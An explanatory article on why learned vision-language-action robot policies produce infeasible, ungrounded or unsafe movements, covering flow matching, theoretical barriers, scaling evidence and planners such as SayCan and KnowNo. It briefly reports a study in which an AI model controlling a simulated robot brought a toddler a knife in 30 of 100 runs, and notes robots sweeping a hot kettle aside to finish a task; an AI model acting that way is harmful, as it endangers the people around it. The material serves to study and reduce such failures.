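# Reducing Hallucinated and Unsafe Actions in Learned Robot Policies

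## What is a hallucinated or unsafe action in a robot?

Factory robots have traditionally repeated movements that engineers programmed in advance. In a newer kind of robot, a neural network learns to take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and to output the next commands for the arm and gripper. Roboticists call this learned function a policy. Such policies can handle jobs that nobody could script in detail, like folding a heap of laundry. They also fail in ways that a scripted arm does not. The network can output a smooth, purposeful-looking movement that no arm could carry out, that ends at an object that isn't there, or that would scald somebody.

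A kitchen robot might be told "bring me the blue mug" when the mug is on the counter behind a kettle that has just boiled. Robots are already attempting such chores. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a household robot in Wuhan that picked up bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. The first 100 robots of that model had entered household testing.

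### How developers build a vision-language-action model

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and generates control commands directly. This excludes systems whose language model only selects from ready-made skills. The paper traces the now-standard design to RT-2, which started from a network pretrained on internet-scale data and was then also trained on robot data.

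Developers begin with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web. It can name a mug, a kettle and steam, but it hasn't been trained to control a robot. Developers add an action head, which outputs movements instead of words, and train the network by imitation learning. People steer robots through tasks by remote control while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the recorded commands. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used this method in *π0* at the company Physical Intelligence. They added an action head with 300 million parameters to a vision-language model with 3 billion, and trained the result on more than 10,000 hours of robot data.

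Current versions can be far larger. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached an action head to a model with 552 billion parameters and trained only the action side. Google DeepMind introduced another VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026, and its stated aims include safer operation (InfoQ, *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous*, 2026).

Most VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of movement commands that the network produces all at once. A π0 chunk holds 50 commands, which is one second of movement at the model's top rate. In tests on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, ScaleVLA produced 16 commands at a time, and the robot ran eight of them before the network computed a new chunk from fresh images. Chunks let the robot carry out commands more often than the network can run. ScaleVLA takes about a fifth of a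 second to compute each chunk, which would be far too slow if it produced only one command at a time.

The drawback is that robots typically run a chunk of commands open-loop, without correcting it from new images, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). If somebody slides the kettle into the arm's path just after the network has computed a chunk, the remaining commands in that chunk still follow the original path.

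### From random noise to a movement

π0 and ScaleVLA both generate their chunks by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a movement in a few steps. A chunk is just a list of numbers, one for each joint or gripper setting at each moment. During training, the procedure takes a recorded chunk *A* and draws a list of random noise *ε* of the same length. It then picks a number *τ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

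*A*(*τ*) = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

The mixture is pure noise at *τ* = 0 and the demonstration at *τ* = 1. The action head receives the mixture, the value of *τ*, the robot's joint positions and the features that the vision-language model computed from the images and instruction. From these it predicts *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction.

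In the kitchen, there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The action head starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves the numbers a small step in that direction, and repeats. ScaleVLA takes four such steps and π0 takes ten. Suppose one number in the chunk sets how far the wrist shifts sideways, the right value is 0.4, and the noise starts at −0.8. The direction is 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2, and four quarter-steps along it give −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4.

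Because flow matching starts from random noise, it can reproduce different ways of doing the same task. If some demonstrators reached round the kettle on the left and others on the right, one draw of noise can lead to the left-hand route and another to the right-hand one. A network that learned only the average would aim at the kettle itself. But the randomness also means that the same policy, given the same kitchen and the same instruction, can produce a good movement on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

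This procedure doesn't test whether the finished list of numbers describes a path an arm can follow. Training measures how close a path is to the demonstrations, and a path that hits the kettle because it is two centimetres too far to one side is numerically very close to a good one.

### Learning from trials

Errors can also compound in a policy trained by imitation. A small error puts the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, which makes the policy's next output less reliable. Black and colleagues point out that good demonstrations teach little about recovery because they contain so few mistakes to recover from.

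Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy from the outcomes of its own attempts. Each attempt, from start to success or failure, is a trial. The reward is the score, for instance 1 if the mug reaches the table and 0 if it does not. Since it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which movement led to it, many methods also train a value function, which estimates from the present situation how well the trial will turn out. The estimate is high when the gripper holds the mug securely and drops when the mug tips over. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function to predict how many steps remained until success.

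The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. Training favours actions with a high advantage. The policy can also learn from interventions, in which a person takes over during a trial to prevent or correct a mistake.

If the reward depends only on delivering the mug, a trial that knocks the kettle over and still delivers the mug gets the full score. Some researchers therefore record a safety cost, a count of safety violations that they keep separate from the reward.

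### Action hallucination and plan hallucination

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, give "hallucination" an exact meaning for robots. They define a test of physical validity, a function *f* of the robot's current physical state *s* and a proposed action *a*:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if executing *a* from *s* respects every relevant physical and environmental constraint, and 0 otherwise.

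An action hallucination is an action that scores 0. Soh and Lim's examples include passing through a solid obstacle and exceeding the range of a joint. For a chunk, the test covers every moment of the motion, so a reach that starts and ends in free space still scores 0 if the arm would have to cross the kettle in between. Because the policy starts from random noise, Soh and Lim measure hallucination as the probability that a noise draw in a given state produces an invalid action. They also prove that, under stated assumptions, a policy that covers both routes round an obstacle must sometimes output an action between the two.

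A sequence of actions is a plan hallucination unless every action in it scores 1 and the final state meets the goal. "Plan" here means the movements themselves, whether or not anyone wrote the steps down.

The word "hallucination" comes from research on language models, where it usually means fluent output that conflicts with the facts, a source text or an image. Soh and Lim also judge output against an outside standard, but they use physical and task validity instead of truth. A reader can check a chatbot's description of a nonexistent blue mug before relying on it, whereas a robot may be several commands into a bad chunk before anyone notices. Validity also depends on where things are, so the same reach is fine when the kettle is on the stove and impossible when it is on the counter.

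A model's safe answers in text are weak evidence that it will act safely when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so this figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

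### Infeasible, unfaithful, unsafe, unsuccessful

These four faults are different, and a robot can commit one without the others, though in everyday speech people might describe them all as "the robot got it wrong".

| What the robot does | Feasible? | Faithful to scene and instruction? | Safe? | Successful? | In Soh and Lim's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the mug through the kettle | No | Yes | No | No | Action and plan hallucination |
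| Grasps at an empty spot; the mug is in the dishwasher | Yes | No | Usually | No | Plan hallucination |
| Sweeps the hot kettle aside and delivers the mug | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither, unless a constraint protects the kettle |
| Stops short of the kettle and stays there | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Plan hallucination |

Closing a gripper on air breaks no physical law, so the second row passes the validity test. It fails on grounding, the match between a model's words, plans or movements and the actual scene and robot's abilities. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced this fault by removing a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene. The policy still reached for the bottle's usual spot and carried out the grasp. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm followed nearly the same path, so there the policy was unfaithful to the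 instruction rather than to the scene.

Researchers use "hallucination" in different ways. Zhou and colleagues call the empty grasp a hallucination too. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses "state hallucination" for a robot that carries on as if it had achieved something it had not, for example by moving an empty gripper to the table and opening it there. Neither case has to involve an infeasible movement, so "hallucination rates" from different papers may count quite different events.

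An unsafe action is one that can harm people, objects or the robot, whether or not it is feasible and completes the task. An ordinary score records the case in the third row as a success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts trials into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Its simulated hazards include hot zones and narrow clearances. For heat, the safety score is the distance to the hot region minus a minimum safe distance, and a negative score is a violation. An arm that moves just outside the limit also accumulates a penalty, even if it touches nothing.

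Unsafe success is common, at least in simulation. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine policies on simulated kitchen tasks and found that between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful trials broke at least one safety rule. Moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres can count as a violation, so these figures include nudges as well as heavy blows. The rules also don't account for heat, so sweeping a kettle aside would count only as displacing an object, even if the kettle were full of boiling water.

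The movement alone doesn't show whether an action is safe. Sweeping aside a cold, empty kettle may do no harm, even though the arm follows the same path as it would with a hot, full one. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenes with matched movements but different risks. For example, handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife require much the same skill, so both pass a feasibility test. Soh and Lim's validity test could exclude handing over the knife or sweeping aside the hot kettle, but only if somebody had listed the relevant constraint beforehand.

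The fourth row shows the opposite problem. Under a literal reading of the definition, a robot that halts in front of the kettle has produced a plan hallucination, because the mug never arrives. That seems harsh, since halting may be the best available choice. When Soh and Lim analyse planners that can decline to act, they count abstention separately.

However, a robot that fails to complete a task has not necessarily been cautious. A robot that declines to reach past the kettle scores zero, and so does one that tries and misses. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eight VLAs instructions that the scene made impossible or contradictory. Completion of the original task fell by at least 17 percentage points for every model, but the recorded paths suggest that this was not restraint, because the arms often kept heading for the original target and failed later.

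### The planner and the policy

Many robots divide the work between two models. A planner, usually a large vision-language model, writes steps such as "pick up the blue mug" and "bring it to the table". The policy turns each step into arm movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes this arrangement, with one model that issues short instructions and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that carries them out. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from Grid Robotics, adds a fast controller underneath that keeps the body stable and enforces its mechanical limits.

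Systems differ in how they divide planning from motor control. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the vision-language-action (VLA) model with a library of motor skills that the planner calls. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Galbot's team had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, output numerical robot actions itself. They reported that the model could make useful decisions about the task without controlling the robot reliably.

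Both the planner and the policy can make errors. The planner may write "take the mug from the hook" in a kitchen with no hook, or "push the kettle out of the way" when the kettle is full, and a skilled policy will then carry out the bad step competently. The planner may also move on to "bring it to the table" after a missed grasp, unless it checks the camera first. In other cases the planner writes the right step, "pick up the blue mug behind the kettle", but the policy outputs a path through the kettle. A check on the written plan would not catch this error.

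## Would more data and larger models remove hallucinated actions?

Language models improved greatly when developers trained larger ones on more text, and several robotics companies expect the same of robot policies. Soh and Lim conclude that robust VLAs are unlikely to come from scale alone. They prove three limits on policies that turn random noise into movement, which they call the topological, precision and horizon barriers. These limits apply however much data a policy is trained on, though more data can change the values of the quantities in them.

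The main analysis assumes that the action head has the exact positions of the arm, the mug and the kettle, so any remaining hallucination must come from how the head generates movements. Poor camera images and hidden objects would cause additional errors.

### Two safe routes with a kettle between them

Suppose the action head decides only how far to the left or right of the kettle's centre the wrist will pass on its way to the mug. Passing at least 10 centimetres away on either side is safe, and anything closer hits the kettle. The safe actions form two separate groups, and the policy has learned from its demonstrators to use both.

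One draw of noise may send the wrist left of the kettle and another may send it right. The action head is continuous in its noise input, meaning that a tiny change in the noise makes only a tiny change in the movement. Gradually changing the first draw into the second therefore shifts the wrist's path from left to right, and some path in between must hit the kettle. Noise values close to the one that produces that path also cause a collision, so there is a positive probability of drawing a bad value. Soh and Lim call this set of bad values the seam. No amount of training data will remove it as long as the policy is continuous and uses both routes.

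A positive probability could still be one in a billion, so they also derive a minimum for noise drawn from a normal distribution. It depends on how wide the forbidden gap is and how sharply the policy responds to noise. *W* is half the width of the gap, here 10 centimetres. *L* is the most that the action can change per unit of noise, say one metre of wrist movement. Dividing one by the other gives *W*/*L* = 0.1, the smallest change in the noise that could carry the wrist from the edge of a safe group to the middle of the gap. The bound is:

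*H* ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pᵢ*) + *W*/*L*) − *pᵢ*] − *q*

*H* is the hallucination rate and *pᵢ* is the probability that the noise leads to group *i*. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The sum runs over all the groups. The tail term *q* is the probability of an unusually large draw, for which the ceiling *L* may not hold. The calculation below omits *q*.

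If the two safe routes are equally likely, each has probability *p*, and *H* is the remaining 1 − 2*p*. Substituting these values into the formula cancels the 2*p* on both sides and leaves Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + 0.1) ≤ 0.5. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is at most −0.1, so *p* is at most about 0.46. The two safe routes together account for at most about 92% of the draws, so at least about 8% send the wrist into the kettle.

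That rate would be far too high for a kitchen robot, but it depends heavily on *L*. If the policy responds to noise ten times as sharply, the minimum falls to 0.8%. *L* is the policy's steepest response anywhere in the normal range of noise, so one steep stretch is enough to make the minimum small. Soh and Lim point out that developers usually prefer smooth policies, because smoothness is associated with stable training and steady behaviour, and that this preference raises the minimum.

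The policy can also drop one of the routes. If it goes right only 1% of the time, the same formula gives a minimum of about 0.7%. If it always goes left, the minimum is zero, because the noise no longer has to lead from one group to the other. Machine-learning researchers call this mode collapse and usually treat it as a defect. It may not matter for fetching a mug, since nobody needs the robot to vary its route.

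A discrete choice avoids the barrier while keeping both routes available. One component first picks "left" or "right", and the action head then generates a movement for that side only. The continuity assumption no longer holds because the output can jump across the gap. Soh and Lim recommend such designs and point to existing policies that perform better with them. However, the component that picks the side, often the planner, can pick a blocked one.

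Soh and Lim tested the theory on a toy problem in which safe actions lay in parallel strips with forbidden gaps between them. They trained flow-matching models and diffusion models, a closely related type, and drew a million samples for each setting. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the number of strips and also grew with *W*/*L*, as the theorem predicts. The experiment involved no robot, and the training data used every strip equally, which is the least favourable case.

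### Do trained policies keep both routes?

Evidence from robot benchmarks suggests that learned policies often don't produce separate groups of actions. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups where they should be easiest to find. One test used Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block. They put the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where going left and going right are equally good, and sampled many actions from a trained flow-matching policy. Every path went to the same side.

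They then replaced the policy's random draw with the average of 64 draws. Success fell only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a set of kitchen tasks, and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. If the policy had really used both routes, the average would have run through the obstacle and success would have dropped sharply.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the datasets are too sparse to teach two routes. Camera images and joint positions vary so much that two demonstrators rarely act differently in nearly the same situation, so the network learns one action for each. If this explanation is right, much larger datasets could bring the conflict back, because they would contain more cases in which people in almost identical kitchens took opposite routes. They leave open how often such conflicts occur when a policy learns many tasks at once.

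Another reason to be careful with the 8% is that a real action chunk contains many numbers, and the arm could also lift over the kettle or stop short of it. These physically valid actions can connect the left-hand group to the right-hand group without a collision. Soh and Lim accept that the set of safe actions is often connected when each movement is small. The gap then reappears among the actions that make progress, and a draw from the seam may make the arm dither harmlessly in front of the kettle. That would still count as a plan hallucination if the mug never arrived, but it is a much better failure than a collision.

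The theorem also applies to only one fixed scene at a time. A policy may go left in one kitchen and right in another without violating the bound. But a network is usually continuous in its camera input as well, so with a counter arrangement partway between those of the two kitchens, the policy could similarly produce an action between left and right.

### Hitting a thin target

Grasping the mug is difficult for a different reason. The good grasps may all belong to one group, but that group is very thin. In Soh and Lim's example, seven numbers describe a grasp: three for the hand's position, two for its tilt and two for the direction it points. A good side grasp can vary in only two ways, by moving around the mug or up and down it. Everything else has to be right, including the hand's distance from the mug.

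The ideal grasps therefore form a two-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional space, and a tolerance *δ* thickens that surface into a narrow tube. The tube's volume is proportional to *δ*⁵, because five of the seven dimensions have to be accurate. Halving the tolerance cuts the volume by a factor of 32, so the policy has to pack its outputs up to 32 times as densely to hit the tube as often as before.

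In general, with *d* numbers in an action and *k* ways in which a good one can vary, the precision barrier is:

*H* ≥ 1 − *C* *δ*^(*d* − *k*) × (highest density of actions inside the tube)

where *C* is a constant that depends on the shape of the surface. Soh and Lim show that a generator can reach the necessary density in two ways. It can collapse, which means squeezing a large region of noise into a tiny region of actions, or it can fold, which means sending many separate regions of noise to the same actions. A generator that does neither must hallucinate. Ideal flow matching is reversible, so two different draws of noise never end at exactly the same action. That rules out folding, and only collapse is left.

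Collapsing everything in one step requires an extremely uneven function, which is hard to train. Refining in many steps spreads the change out. If each step shrinks distances to 80% of what they were, ten steps shrink them to about 11%. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. In the mug example, if no step shrinks distances to less than 80%, halving the tolerance adds about 3.1 steps to the minimum.

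This part of the theory defines every action outside the tube as a hallucination, even a grasp that misses the mug by a centimetre. The precision barrier therefore covers some errors that are just imprecise movements.

The barrier also assumes that noise spreads the policy's actions out. If a policy has collapsed completely and produces the same grasp whatever the noise, the bound no longer applies, but the grasp can still be in the wrong place. This matters because Pan and colleagues found that regression, in which the network outputs a single action directly, did about as well as flow matching on most tasks when both used the same network designs. Across their 28 benchmarks, regression fell behind mainly on tasks that needed high precision.

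They then built a policy that makes a first guess and corrects it once, with random noise added during training but not when it runs. On the LIBERO-10 task suite, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow matching with ten steps and 78.0% for regression. More refinement steps also helped a flow-matching policy on Push-T, where paths that had run straight into the block went around its side instead.

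Soh and Lim take these results as support for their theory. The results do support repeated refinement, but the theory can't be the whole explanation. A regression policy has no spread of actions to concentrate, so a failure to concentrate them can't explain why it does worse on precise tasks. Pan and colleagues write that the mechanism is still unknown.

### Small failure rates multiply

Fetching a mug takes many actions in a row, and all of them have to leave the task achievable. If each has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that 100 in a row will is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is about 90%. This is the horizon barrier:

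Probability of success ≤ *γ*₁ × *γ*₂ × … × *γ*ₜ

Each *γ* is the policy's highest probability of choosing an action that keeps the goal within reach, taken over all states from which it could still finish in the steps remaining. The gap and the thin tube both lower these probabilities, and the reductions compound over a long task.

Not every mistake counts as a failed step, so the calculation is less pessimistic than it looks. A step fails only if it makes the task impossible to complete, for example by knocking the mug off the counter or using up the remaining time. If the gripper misses the mug but there is time to try again, the step doesn't count as failed. A policy that recovers well can therefore make many mistakes and still have a *γ* very close to 1.

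Longer chunks reduce the number of decisions. A robot that carries out 100 commands in chunks of ten makes only ten decisions, and if each has a 99% chance of success, it would complete the task about 90% of the time. But ten commands are harder to get right than one, particularly when the arm has to stay inside a thin tube. If the success rate per chunk drops to 95%, the overall success rate falls to about 60%. Soh and Lim expect the best length to lie in between. They also see a benefit in generating a long chunk and carrying out only the first part, as ScaleVLA does. Checking candidate plans before the robot moves can help too, if the checker rarely approves a bad one.

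### When one error leads to the next

That calculation uses the same 99% at every step, but the figure may not stay constant for a policy trained by imitation, because its errors can compound. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, without further help from the demonstrator, the resulting error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. That result suits problems with discrete choices, such as chess moves.

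The worst case is much worse for continuous actions, such as robot movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some tasks, a policy's error when it acts for itself exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even if the demonstrator is perfectly consistent and the physical system is stable, meaning that it settles by itself after a disturbance.

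If a one-millimetre error grows exponentially, by 10% at every step, it reaches almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps. If more data halved the initial error, the policy would take only about seven more steps to drift just as far off course.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A policy that copies the demonstrator closely enough to do well on the training data will destabilise one of them. The result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, as long as the policy is smooth and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the situation.

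Many current policies don't meet those conditions. In simulations of one of these difficult systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a plain regression policy drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and one that ran chunks of four or eight actions did better still. In a stable system, running a whole chunk without new images keeps the policy from reacting to its own small errors and making them bigger.

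The choice of data also matters. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain imitation avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the same two remedies, chunks and more varied data. A thousand extra hours of flawless mug-fetching could therefore help less than a few hours in which the arm starts from awkward positions and must recover. If the system is unstable, expert demonstrations alone, however many, cannot prevent exponential error in the worst case.

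### The case for scale

Larger training runs have still produced better robots. The most careful test among the 2026 results is in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin et al., 2026). Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of movement data from people doing everyday jobs with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. For the scaling experiments, the researchers pretrained the same model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of this data. They then gave each version the same further training on robot data and had it tidy shoes, pack bags, organise tables and tidy sofas in places that were not in its training data.

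| Pretraining data | Parameters | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| About 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| About 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| About 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

The last doubling of the data still added six percentage points, and Guo and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports the same trend for data from real two-armed robots, where success rose consistently as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

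*GEN-1* (2026), from the robotics company Generalist, describes a policy pretrained on more than half a million hours of human activity. After training on about one hour of robot data per task, it succeeded 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on these tasks, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. The new policy also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human help.

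These numbers are hard to reconcile with a pessimistic reading of the horizon barrier. If a task takes 100 steps, a 99% success rate requires a success rate of about 99.99% per step, and GEN-1 evidently achieves roughly that on tasks it has practised. However, the results don't isolate the effect of scale, because Generalist also used reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Generalist also acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

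Success rates are much lower on harder tests. On RoboCasa365, a large set of simulated kitchen tasks, Guo and colleagues' policy completed 80% of single-skill tasks, 57% of longer tasks that it had seen in training and 32% of longer tasks that it had not. The best earlier policy completed 15% of the unseen longer tasks. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the new policy beat every earlier system on precision and on long tasks, but its success rates were only 19% and 24%, respectively. These results are consistent with the precision and horizon barriers, but a policy can also fail such tasks because it misinterprets the instruction or misjudges an object's position.

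### What the scaling results leave out

None of these studies counted hallucinated actions. Guo and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and recorded movements, the success rate and, for some tasks, partial progress. A 79% success rate means 21% of trials failed, and those failures could be impossible reaches, missed grasps or correct movements that took too long. The successful trials could also contain hallucinations. In a successful simulated trial that Fan and colleagues examined, the contact force exceeded its limit and returned to normal within a single control step.

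The distance between a policy's actions and recorded movements is also a doubtful substitute. It fell steadily, and success rose, as Xiaomi's models and datasets grew. But when Pan and colleagues compared different kinds of policy, they found nearly the same error on held-out demonstrations despite clearly different success rates. The policies differed in how sensible their actions remained after a disturbance pushed the robot off the demonstrated path.

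Some evidence suggests that better policies are also safer. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, ACT, one of the weaker policies, behaved unsafely in 54% of its failures, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-oft, a stronger one. Stronger policies also tended to have fewer unsafe successes. This makes sense if many accidents result from poor perception and control, which more training should improve. But all the policies tested were still unsafe, and they differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

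Capable models can also be very unsafe. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight vision-language models steering through simulated scenes in real time. They reached the goal in 94.4% of trials but did so safely in only 0.7%. They averaged 41 collisions per trial in the hard scenes and 24 in the easy ones, although the success rate was the same. Differences in response time accounted for 78% of the variation in collision counts across models. That figure is rough because there were only eight models, but it suggests that a larger model could hit more things if it takes longer to respond.

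Scale may even bring new behaviour that needs restraining. Generalist reports that GEN-1 improvises in ways nobody explicitly trained, such as reaching for falling objects, and says that this can sometimes be a liability. A robot that usefully catches a falling mug could endanger a bystander by lunging after a falling kettle, and training on more successful catches would not necessarily teach it the difference.

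More data and larger models will probably make hallucinated actions rarer, since many of them must come from poor perception and imprecise control. The theory gives good reasons to doubt that they will disappear, but it doesn't establish how many would remain in a real kitchen. Researchers could measure this. They could run Xiaomi's whole series of models through a test like *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which checks whether VLAs can produce collision-free movements around obstacles. Counting impossible movements separately from missed grasps would show whether hallucinations fall as fast as failures do.

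## How can a language model's plan be limited to what the robot can do?

A language model can suggest steps that are reasonable in general but impossible for a particular robot in its current surroundings. If somebody asks for help with a spilled drink, the model may recommend vacuuming, even though the robot has no vacuum cleaner and couldn't use one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that limits the language model to a list of skills the robot has already learned and weights each skill by the robot's estimated chance of succeeding at it in its current situation. Later systems could also ask a person which step is right or refuse an instruction that the robot can't carry out.

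### Scoring each skill twice

Every skill in SayCan has a policy that performs it, a value function, and a short name such as "pick up the sponge". Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so each one estimates the probability that its skill will succeed from the robot's current state. Roboticists call this an affordance score, after a psychology term for what an environment allows an animal to do.

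The language model doesn't write a plan in its own words. For each skill, SayCan reads off the probability that the model assigns to the skill's name as the next line of a plan for the instruction. It then multiplies the two scores:

*P*(skill makes progress) ∝ *P*(skill is the right next step | instruction) × *P*(skill succeeds | current state)

The robot performs the skill with the highest product. SayCan then adds that skill's name to the plan and scores the whole list again. This repeats until "done" has the highest product.

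Suppose the robot is standing by the table when somebody asks for the blue mug. The list below shows only three of the skills, with invented scores.

| Where the robot is | Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the table | Pick up the blue mug | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| At the table | **Go to the counter** | 0.25 | 0.90 | **0.225** |
| At the table | Push the kettle aside | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
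| At the counter | Pick up the blue mug | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| At the counter | **Push the kettle aside** | 0.20 | 0.85 | **0.17** |
| At the counter | Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Judged by language alone, "pick up the blue mug" is the best step in both cases. It fails in the first because the mug is across the room, a problem SayCan is designed to address. It fails in the second because a kettle of boiling water is in the way, and the robot pushes it across the counter.

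The value function is correct there, since the arm probably can push a kettle, but its training reward covered success and not harm. The formula also treats a failed skill as making no progress, so scalding somebody and closing the gripper on air both count as zero. The language model could have given the step a low score, but SayCan's model received only text, which didn't include the fact that the kettle was hot.

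### What the value functions added

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on a one-armed mobile robot, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. They gave it 101 instructions involving 15 objects. Three people judged each plan and each attempt to carry it out, and at least two had to call it a success. In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, 84% of plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

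Without the value functions, only 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct, so the value functions removed about half of the planning errors. A third version let the language model write steps freely and matched each one to the most similar skill on the list, and 74% of its plans were correct.

The biggest gain came on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and the kitchen, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot had already done part of the job. The value functions raised the number of correct plans from two to seven. On plainly worded commands such as "move the rice chips to the far counter", 93% of plans were correct with or without the value functions. Eleven instructions is a small sample, but the pattern fits the purpose of the method.

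The language model caused 65% of the remaining errors, often by ending the plan after fetching one object out of two. It also had trouble with requests like "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The value functions caused the other 35%.

A correct plan also doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete the task. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. SayCan couldn't easily respond when a skill failed despite a high score, because nothing reported the failure to the language model.

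The fixed list of skills is the other main limitation. A robot without a skill for moving kettles will never plan to move one, even when that would be sensible. Every new skill also needs its own policy behaviour and value estimate.

### What newer planners have kept

Most planners in 2026 are vision-language models, so they can detect whether a mug is on the counter. SayCan's language model could get this information only through the value functions. If the planner passes its instructions to a VLA, as in Gemini Robotics 1.5, it can phrase them freely, so there is no short list of skills to score.

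The list hasn't disappeared, though, since some planners, such as HomeBody's, still choose from a library of skills.

It is hard to tell whether the newer planners judge a robot's abilities better than SayCan's value functions did. Ahn and colleagues could switch off the value functions and count how many plans went wrong, but a single large model that generates the next step from camera images has no separate part to switch off. The images also show where a mug is but not whether the robot's gripper can hold it when it is full. A planner can also misinterpret the images, as the Claude models did in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' tests.

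So the language-only planner looks outdated, but the need for an estimate of what this robot can do here does not.

### Asking when several steps look right

SayCan always performs the top-scoring skill, even if the runner-up is almost as good. In the counter example, it chose a skill that scored 0.17 over one that scored 0.14, though a person might have wanted to be asked first. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planner that asks in such cases. It decides when to ask using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

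The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The system then gives the model all five options as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each letter. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long sentences, which tend to get lower probabilities because they contain more words.

Those probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo needs calibration. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each. For every scenario they calculated a score:

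*κ* = 1 − (the model's confidence in the right option)

A high *κ* means the model gave the right answer little weight. Suppose the user wants the right option to be in the set at least 85% of the time, so the permitted error rate *ε* is 0.15. KnowNo sorts the 400 scores from low to high and takes the 341st, since ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341. If that score is 0.8, the set will contain every option that the model gives a confidence of at least 0.2.

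This works because the score of a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to land at any of the 401 positions in the ranking. There is therefore at least an 85% chance that the score is no higher than the 341st, in which case the right option passes the threshold.

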